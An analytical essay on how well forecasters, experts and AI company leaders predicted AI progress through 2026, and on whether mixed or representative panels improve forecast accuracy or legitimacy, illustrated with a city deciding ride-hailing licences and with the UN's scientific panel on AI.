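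On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The next day, the community that maintains Lean, a language for writing proofs that computers can check, certified it as correct.

No mixture of professions would have made much difference, because no profession stood out. Some individuals did stand out, with a tenth of LEAP's experts giving a chance of at least 44.5 percent by the end of 2027. The 2054 median also makes it doubtful that a panel weighted towards academic machine-learning researchers, whom people often treat as insiders, would have been more bullish.

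The question could still resolve "no" for 2027. To resolve "yes", it requires a credible report from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which sponsors the prizes, that AI found a solution or substantially helped humans find one. The institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize, so the earliest possible award is in November 2028, though it might report the solution sooner. Several panelists had given this rule as their reason for a low forecast. A forecast of 10 percent will score 0.81 if the institute reports in time and 0.01 if it doesn't. It would help to read skeptics' reasons before using these scores to rank them, because some doubted the institute's speed rather than AI's ability.

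### Skeptics and company leaders

In Todd's comparison, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. Experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were somewhat too optimistic, and a good rule would have been to expect whatever they promised in six months to take six to 18 months.

Company leaders look much worse in AI Forecast Ledger. By September 2026 it had settled five of the 11 predictions it follows, counting the olympiad gold as a hit and the other four as misses. Three of the misses were from company leaders. Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic that AI would write 90 percent of code. The fourth was an older forecast by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that AI would make radiologists obsolete.

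Both verdicts can be correct, because a prediction that comes true eight months late counts as a miss in the Ledger but as a fairly good forecast under Todd's rule. The Ledger also covers the most prominent predictions, which are more likely to be extreme. Neither record includes Brier scores, because the leaders rarely attach probabilities to their claims.

A forecast by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, shows how much the grading rule matters. In January 2025 he said that his company, working with mathematicians, was close to solving a Millennium Prize Problem, and that the result would appear within a year or 18 months. The problem concerned the Navier-Stokes equation, which describes fluid flow. Todd reports that OpenAI solved it in September 2026, two months after Hassabis's deadline. Graded only on timing, his forecast was nearly right, although it named the wrong company.

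Skeptics' claims are harder to score because many have no date. In June 2025, the president of the Clay institute said AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious on the prize problems. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came 17 months later. According to Todd, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few who foresaw the progress in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". That counts against Marcus only on mathematics. Acemoglu's very low productivity forecast covers ten years, so it is too early to score.

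*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI systems taking over programming and then becoming superintelligent, all within 2027. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, found that the measurable quantities were moving at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. With more data in July 2026, they raised this to about 75 percent.

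The scenario predicted faster progress than occurred, while LEAP's experts predicted slower progress. They expected the FrontierMath score to rise by 12 points in the second half of 2025, and it rose by almost 22. The two comparisons measure different things and can't simply be averaged. Still, a panel with both kinds of forecaster would have had some members above the truth and some below it, which neither group in the XPT could provide on AI test scores. The scenario is hard to grade because it described what its writers thought was the single most likely course of events, and their median forecast was slower.

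Todd's account of his own mistakes suggests a limit to this kind of balancing. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast a value halfway between the old trend and the new one. A panel split evenly between believers in each trend would also have underestimated progress. His other mistake was to add percentage points when progress was steady on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, a rise from 2 to 4 percent suggests a later rise from 10 to 20, not 10 to 12. A panelist of any profession who knew this could have helped a crowd that was making the same mistake.

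### Revenue, jobs and politics

Forecasts that AI would have little effect on the wider economy have been more accurate so far. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large change in economic growth or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. Karger and colleagues review the evidence for early effects, including a study of American workers which found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to other workers. A Danish study found a similar decline, but it was not strongly linked to whether firms used AI.

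A panel made up only of company leaders might have been wrong about employment. Altman's agents did not join the workforce when he predicted. Amodei suggested in 2025 that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent within five years, a forecast that remains open until 2030. But a panel of insiders would not necessarily have agreed with its most outspoken members. LEAP's industry experts gave forecasts similar to those of its economists, and Todd was bullish on capabilities but still correct about employment. Forecasting no large effect within 18 months also takes little skill, since the no-change rule gives the same forecast.

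Some economic forecasts were too low. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7 percent. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to earn a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached a rate of $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would be earning only $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

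AI Digest's readers also underestimated revenue. They expected three companies to be earning $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which included an outdated number for OpenAI. The correct figure was about $6.4 billion. Their forecast implies growth by a factor of 3.4, which would give about $21.8 billion from the correct starting figure, so the outdated number could account for some 40 percent of the miss. The organiser could have prevented this error by checking the question. Recruiting historians or economists would not have removed it, because every participant saw the same number.

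The same readers were too high on public opinion. They expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and about 0.6 percent did. Repeating the previous year's figure would have missed by about 0.2 points instead of 1.4. This is the sort of question on which a pollster or a political scientist might have helped a panel of AI enthusiasts. (They may have been early more than wrong, as Nardo writes that AI politics was dormant until mid-2026.)

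Nardo sees the same pattern in *What 2026 Looks Like*, a forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, before *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo correctly foresaw chatbots, models that write notes to themselves as they reason, and the rough size of the largest training run in 2024. He also expected a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split along ideological lines, with a separate Christian or Mormon network, but neither happened. In *AI 2027*, China centralises its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another.

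This is a reasonable argument for adding political expertise to a panel of technical forecasters, but nobody has scored political scientists on the same questions, and they might have done no better.

### What other panels would have forecast

LEAP's published quartiles can be used to estimate how much a different mix of panelists would have changed the forecasts. This estimate assumes a panel of ten who all give the median expert's forecast, three of whom are then replaced with experts at the slower or faster quartile. For white-collar jobs, "faster" means more job losses. All figures are percentages.

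| Question | Ten median experts | With three slower | With three faster | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 31 | 29.9 | 33.0 | 40.7 |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2027 | 55 | 50.9 | 59.5 | at least 94 |
| Chance of AI help on a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030 | 20 | 17 | 29 | proof in November 2026, ruling pending |
| Growth in white-collar jobs, 2025 to 2030 | 2 | 2.9 | 0.2 | open |

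Adding enthusiasts would have improved each of the mathematics forecasts surprisingly little, while adding skeptics would have made them worse. Three more enthusiasts would have closed about a fifth of the gap between forecast and outcome on the first question and about a ninth on the second. The enthusiasts came from the same panel as everyone else, and almost all of that panel's forecasts were too low.

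Forecasters who expect slower change may prove more useful on jobs. If the trend before 2025 continues, white-collar employment will grow by 6.8 percent by the end of 2030, and more than three quarters of the experts will have been too pessimistic. If AI replaces many office workers, they will have been too optimistic, and the other three newcomers will help. The people who doubt that AI will affect jobs are not necessarily the ones who doubted the FrontierMath scores.

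Including more economists probably wouldn't have changed any of these forecasts much, because forecasts differed so little between professions in LEAP. Including more staff from leading laboratories might have raised the forecasts of test scores, if their views match their leaders' statements. LEAP had too few respondents from these companies to tell.

The enthusiasts look like good recruits only in hindsight. Recruiting enthusiasts in 2022 for a panel on climate technology would have been a mistake.

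### One period of fast progress

The superforecasters gave the actual outcome a lower probability than the experts did on all four of the XPT's AI questions. All four outcomes resulted from language models improving faster than either group expected, so this record is closer to a single coin toss than to four independent results, which would all favor the experts one time in 16 if the groups were equally good. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the METR results reflect the same progress. If that progress had stalled in 2024, the skeptics would probably have been more accurate on nearly all of these tests.

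Nobody randomly assigned these forecasters to mixed and uniform panels, but an analyst could approximate that experiment by drawing thousands of ten-person panels from LEAP's respondents, some from a single profession and some from several, and scoring them on the resolved questions. The Forecasting Research Institute doesn't appear to have published accuracy scores by profession, but the two kinds of panel would probably score about the same because the forecasts are so similar.

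A more promising test is due at the end of 2027, when LEAP's question about driverless cars resolves. Experts expect these cars to provide 7 percent of American ride-hailing trips that year and superforecasters expect 2 percent, up from an estimated 0.27 percent in late 2024. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, one of the cautious forecasters compares AI to a battery that charges faster than it discharges, because companies must expand city by city and satisfy each regulator in turn. The average of the two groups' forecasts is 4.5 percent. If the actual share is close to that, experts will have guessed too high and superforecasters too low, and averaging their forecasts will have cancelled most of the error.

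## Legitimacy as a reason for a diverse panel

Suppose a city uses forecasts of driverless cars' share of ride-hailing trips to decide how many licences to give human drivers. Adding drivers to the forecasting panel might not make it more accurate. But drivers could object if the city planned their future on the advice of eight engineers and economists who had never spoken to them. If enough councillors sided with the drivers, the council might ignore even a good forecast.

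These are separate arguments. The drivers' claim to be heard holds even if the council would have followed the forecast anyway, while the worry about being ignored depends on how the council reacts. Neither argument requires mixed panels to be more accurate, so the weak results for demographic mixing don't refute them. *Diversity only marginally boosts accuracy of group's predictions* similarly argues that diversity can help boards and juries represent people's interests fairly even though it usually adds little to the accuracy of estimates.

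### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, studied why decision-makers use some scientific advice and ignore the rest. They start with one scientist advising one official. The scientist has to find out what the official needs to know, or the advice will lack salience, meaning relevance to the decision. If a second scientist disagrees, the official must judge which is more credible, meaning more plausible and technically sound. If a second official with different concerns joins in, both officials will ask whether the process was legitimate, meaning that it treated them fairly.

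Advice that falls short on any of the three can fail. Governments largely ignored the Global Biodiversity Assessment, which scientists wrote for them, because it didn't answer their questions. In the early years of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), participants from developing countries complained that it had too few scientists and perspectives from the developing world. The same group's journal article, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), argues that efforts to apply science work better when they strengthen all three qualities together. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* adopts the framework under the names quality, relevance and legitimacy.

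None of the three is the same as accuracy. Credibility comes closest, but people who can't check a forecast judge its credibility by who took part and which organisation ran it. Cash and colleagues add that an audience can later ask whether the scientists were right, though the answer for a forecast about 2040 is years away.

An organiser who wants a "legitimate" panel may therefore want a fair procedure, an audience that trusts the result, or a fair choice of questions. Choosing members by lottery from everyone affected would be fair, but the council might not trust the resulting panel. The council might trust a panel of famous professors even if they had never consulted the drivers. Either panel could spend a year on questions that matter to neither the drivers nor the council.

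LEAP recruited its experts mainly with its audience in mind. Murphy and colleagues sought experts whom policymakers would be inclined to consult, so the panel is a good guide to the advice governments are likely to hear. They call their expert sample representative only in the sense that it matches this pool. That match doesn't show that these experts forecast best, or that the people AI will affect have been consulted. LEAP pursues accuracy separately, by tying pay to it and by planning to compare the groups' forecasting records.

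### What the membership rules are for

The American government has regulated its advisory committees since the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2010), many people thought the committees were wasteful and poorly supervised, and some thought that committees that met in private didn't represent the public interest. The Act requires membership to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the committee's functions. One federal court has since described fair membership as a means to sound advice, but the requirement includes no check on whether the advice proves right. Under the GSA's *Membership Balance Plan Guidance* (2011), agencies that set up committees at their own discretion must write a plan for achieving balance.

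People disagree about what balance means. In *Fairly Balanced*, Brown compares interpretations of the title phrase and argues that people who want science advice free of politics wrongly imply that science can settle political questions. For example, a city can't determine how much it owes its drivers from a forecast of driverless trips, even an accurate one.

In 2004, Congress's auditors at the GAO criticised agencies for appointing some advisory committee members as "representatives" of their fields of expertise. A representative is supposed to speak for a recognisable group, such as taxi drivers, whereas an economist appointed for expertise doesn't speak for economists. On a forecasting panel, a union official who represents drivers may feel bound to give the union's position, but the organiser needs to know what the official believes will happen.

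The IPCC chose 743 experts from about 2,827 nominations for its sixth assessment. In its factsheet on selecting authors, the IPCC (2024) says it mixes regions to keep the reports from leaning towards "the perspective of any one country or group of countries" and to make sure that authors don't overlook questions that matter to particular regions. The first reason concerns bias in the content of the reports, and is the closest any of these rules comes to the argument about shared error. The IPCC doesn't claim to have measured whether mixing regions reduces that bias.

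Regional balance also depends on whether one counts people by citizenship or by institution. Carbon Brief's *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south* reports that half of the current authors are citizens of countries in the global south, whereas Carbon Brief's analysis of earlier assessments counted authors by the country of their institution. A Nigerian scientist at a London university would count towards the south by citizenship but the north by institution. If the aim is to include people who know local conditions, counting by institution is probably better.

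The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets similar rules for the UN's scientific panel on AI. It calls for 40 members with outstanding expertise, an interdisciplinary perspective, gender balance, and "balanced geographic representation to promote scientific understanding". One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, so Americans and Chinese together can hold at most four seats, although most of the leading AI companies are in their countries.

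The phrase about scientific understanding hints at better science, but the UN's leaders mostly emphasise equality between states. Secretary-General António Guterres said the panel would let countries "engage on an equal footing" whatever their technological capacity, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*. When the panel released its preliminary report in July 2026, he praised its science as "drawn from every region" (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). The panel's task is to synthesise existing research, so its accuracy can't be measured with a Brier score.

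Thirty countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD nominated an advisory panel for the first International AI Safety Report, which was chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and published in January 2025. The independent experts who wrote the report had the final say over its content. Government nominations give countries a voice, but they are not evidence of forecasting skill.

### Whether wider membership wins trust

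The vote on the UN panel's members shows how hard it is to please everyone. The General Assembly approved the 40 names by 117 votes to 2, and Russia, China, America's allies and many developing countries voted in favour. The United States voted against, even though two of the members are American. Its delegate said AI governance was not the UN's business and complained that the selection had not been transparent. Ukraine abstained because one member is Russian.

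Wide membership may have helped to win the 117 votes, but countries had other reasons to support a UN body, and the panel had not yet published anything for them to judge. Ukraine's abstention is clearer evidence that membership affects support, because Ukraine said it abstained over one of the members. This fits a warning by Cash and colleagues that including more people can reduce legitimacy among those who object to the newcomers. They add that opening up a process can reduce credibility if the science then looks political. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that scientific bodies lose authority when they fail to balance legitimacy and credibility.

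Members of a diverse group can trust its work less even when it is more accurate. Phillips, Liljenquist and Neale (2009) had three members of the same fraternity or sorority discuss a murder mystery before a newcomer joined them. Groups joined by an outsider identified the culprit more often than groups joined by a fellow member, but they were less confident and thought they had worked together less effectively. Similarly, the traders in ethnically uniform markets described earlier trusted one another's prices more but priced less accurately. These experiments concern trust among members, and an outside audience could react differently.

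The GAO, an experienced auditor, judged that advisory committees must be seen as balanced to be effective. The early complaints about the IPCC support this judgment, but neither source measures how much trust a wider panel gains. An organiser could measure it by showing the same forecast to randomly chosen officials, telling some that the panel was eight engineers and others that it was eight engineers and four drivers. The organiser would then ask how far each official would revise their own estimate.

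Even a large gain in trust helps only if the forecast is good enough. Suppose following the narrow panel's forecast would save the city $10 million, and the council has a 40 percent chance of following it. The expected saving is $4 million. If the mixed panel's slightly worse forecast would save $8 million and the council has a 70 percent chance of following it, the expected saving is $5.6 million. But if following the forecast would cost the city $5 million, the same increase in trust raises the expected loss from $2 million to $3.5 million.

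### Landemore's argument for inclusive groups

An organiser wouldn't have to choose between fairness and accuracy if inclusive groups also judged better. Landemore (2012), in *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters*, argues that they do. With a premise about uncertainty that Romaniega quotes from her later work, the argument runs as follows:

1. Some political choices are better than others, by a standard that doesn't depend on how people made the choice.
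2. A group's judgment depends on its members' ability and their cognitive diversity. Diversity matters more when members solve a problem together, and as much as ability when someone merely combines their separate judgments.
3. Democracies do both. People deliberate to find and improve the options, then vote, which amounts to predicting which option is best.
4. Nobody knows which problems politics will bring, so nobody can pick in advance the few people whose ways of thinking will be needed.
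5. The easiest way to get enough different ways of thinking is to include everyone on equal terms.

Landemore concludes that inclusive decisions tend to be better than those of a select few. One premise of her argument rests on the Hong-Page theorem about problem solvers and on the diversity prediction theorem. She illustrates this premise with the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which a single doubtful juror starts a discussion that overturns a mistaken consensus.

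Forecasting meets the first premise more easily than politics does, because events eventually show which forecast was right. The second premise helps less when an organiser simply averages the panel's forecasts. Landemore notes that averaging provides no way to weed out bad contributions, so in this case she claims only that diversity matters as much as ability. The earlier examples with test scores showed that even this claim is too strong.

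She also concedes that her argument fails if people share a bias, because a majority then amplifies the mistake. She considers the worst case unlikely among moderately competent people in a society that encourages dissent. AI forecasts give some reason to doubt this. LEAP's experts, its superforecasters and the public were all free to disagree, yet most of them expected too little progress on FrontierMath, and the public, the most inclusive group, expected the least.

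Romaniega objects that the Hong-Page theorem assumes that no member ever makes a solution worse, which can't be assumed once everyone is included. Landemore has replied to critics that deliberation filters out bad contributions, so an uninformed person can at most delay the conclusion. Romaniega answers that such a person can leave the group stuck on a poor solution. He also argues that the theorem's assumptions, which imply that the diverse group always agrees on the best answer, contradict Landemore's own view that deliberation rarely produces unanimity. Finally, he argues that uncertainty about future problems could equally justify including only people above some threshold of competence. He doesn't recommend this based on the theorem, which he thinks proves little either way.

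In *Revisiting Plato's Cave*, a conference draft, Landemore and Sakai (2024) reply that every theorem's conclusion is contained in its premises but can still be surprising. They accept that a single model is not enough to support the case, and that nobody has formally proved the step from diversity to large numbers. They therefore reviewed later versions of the model, starting from 2,662 publications that cite Hong and Page's work. They conclude that experts are most reliable where the probabilities are known, and that ordinary citizens should have more say as uncertainty grows.

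This narrower claim is more plausible, but models descended from the same original may share its assumptions, just as forecasters who copy one method share its error. The available forecasting record also gives no reason to prefer the public. In the XPT, educated members of the public did far worse than experts and superforecasters on questions that resolved within three years. Perhaps they do better on more distant and uncertain questions, but no one will be able to score those for a long time.

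Even if the argument succeeded, it might support a different panel from the one fairness requires. Landemore (2013) suggests that a small group of representatives may do better if people with unusual perspectives make up a larger share of the group than of the population. Suppose 5 percent of the city's drivers have also worked as remote operators of driverless cars. A proportional panel of 20 drivers would include one of them, but an organiser who cared only about accuracy might want five.

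### A poor record and a strong claim

Suppose the city's panel has eight specialists and four drivers. On past questions about shares of trips, the specialists' average forecast typically missed by 6 percentage points and the drivers' by 12, so their expected squared errors are 36 and 144. The average product of the two groups' errors is 24. The city now asks what share of trips driverless cars will provide three years from now. The specialists' average answer is 16 percent and the drivers' is 4. The organiser could use the drivers' forecasts in three ways.

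| Drivers' role | Drivers' share of the weight | Combined forecast | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for each person | 33 percent | 12 percent | 42.7 |
| A quarter of a specialist's weight, own forecast published | 11 percent | 14.7 percent | 35.0 |
| Choosing questions only | none | 16 percent | 36.0 |

Equal weight raises the panel's typical miss from 6 points to about 6.5. A council might reasonably accept that for a panel the whole city respects. But the increase depends on how poor the drivers' record is. If they typically missed by 20 points and the average product stayed the same, equal weight would raise the panel's typical miss to 8.4.

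Giving the drivers' forecasts a low weight is slightly more accurate than leaving them out, because their errors partly offset the specialists'. The advantage disappears if the average product of the two groups' errors is above about 29. Publishing the drivers' own forecast also lets the council see that they expect much slower change and ask why. The drivers may know that the cars struggle on certain streets, or they may be hoping to keep their jobs. The organiser should publish each group's past record alongside its forecast, since otherwise a campaign against new licences could quote the drivers' 4 percent as if it were as reliable as the specialists' 16 percent.

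Letting the drivers help choose the questions has a precedent. In the early stages of the US National Assessment of Climate Change, regional groups of stakeholders helped set the agenda, and experts then did the analysis. Cash and colleagues describe the first step as an effort to increase salience and legitimacy, and the second as an effort to increase credibility. The city's specialists might have asked only about the share of trips. Drivers would probably also ask what they will earn per hour, how many of those who lose work will find other jobs within a year, and whether driverless cars will serve the outer districts. The answers could matter more to the licensing decision than whether the share of trips is 12 or 16 percent.

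Accuracy scores can't show that an important question was never asked. A panel could forecast the number of trips perfectly and still not tell the council what would happen to the drivers. Whoever chooses the questions can also bias what the council learns, for instance by asking five questions about lost earnings and none about road deaths. Guaranteeing each group a fixed number of questions would limit this bias.

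### Whether unequal weights undo the gain

If an organiser invites drivers for the sake of fairness but gives each one a quarter of a specialist's weight, the drivers may be more offended than if the organiser had never invited them. People judge legitimacy partly by how an organisation produces its information, so it would be especially damaging if the drivers discovered the lower weight later. They could also object that their poor record comes from questions the specialists chose.

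Romaniega proposes a voting scheme that might soften the offence. Everyone would have a weight of at least one, and people who reason better would tend to have more. He presents it as a preliminary idea to test. In an average, though, only the ratio of the weights matters, so setting the minimum at one changes how the discount looks but not its effect. Giving each driver a weight of one and each specialist a weight of four produces the same 14.7 percent as before.

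A better reply separates the forecast from the decision. The drivers have a strong claim to a say in how many licences the city issues, because they will live with the result, but no similar claim to change the forecast. The number of driverless cars on the road in three years doesn't depend on how fairly the panel treated people. The UN's rules similarly require its AI panel's reports to be relevant to policy without prescribing it, which leaves the decisions to governments.

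This reply works only if the drivers have a real say in the decision. If the city uses a formula that turns the forecast directly into a number of licences, weight in the forecast is effectively a vote, and the drivers are right to resent having only a quarter of a vote. Otherwise, the organiser can make unequal weights easier to accept by announcing the weighting rule before anyone forecasts, basing it on questions from every group, and applying it to individuals, so that a driver with a good record counts for more than an economist with a bad one.
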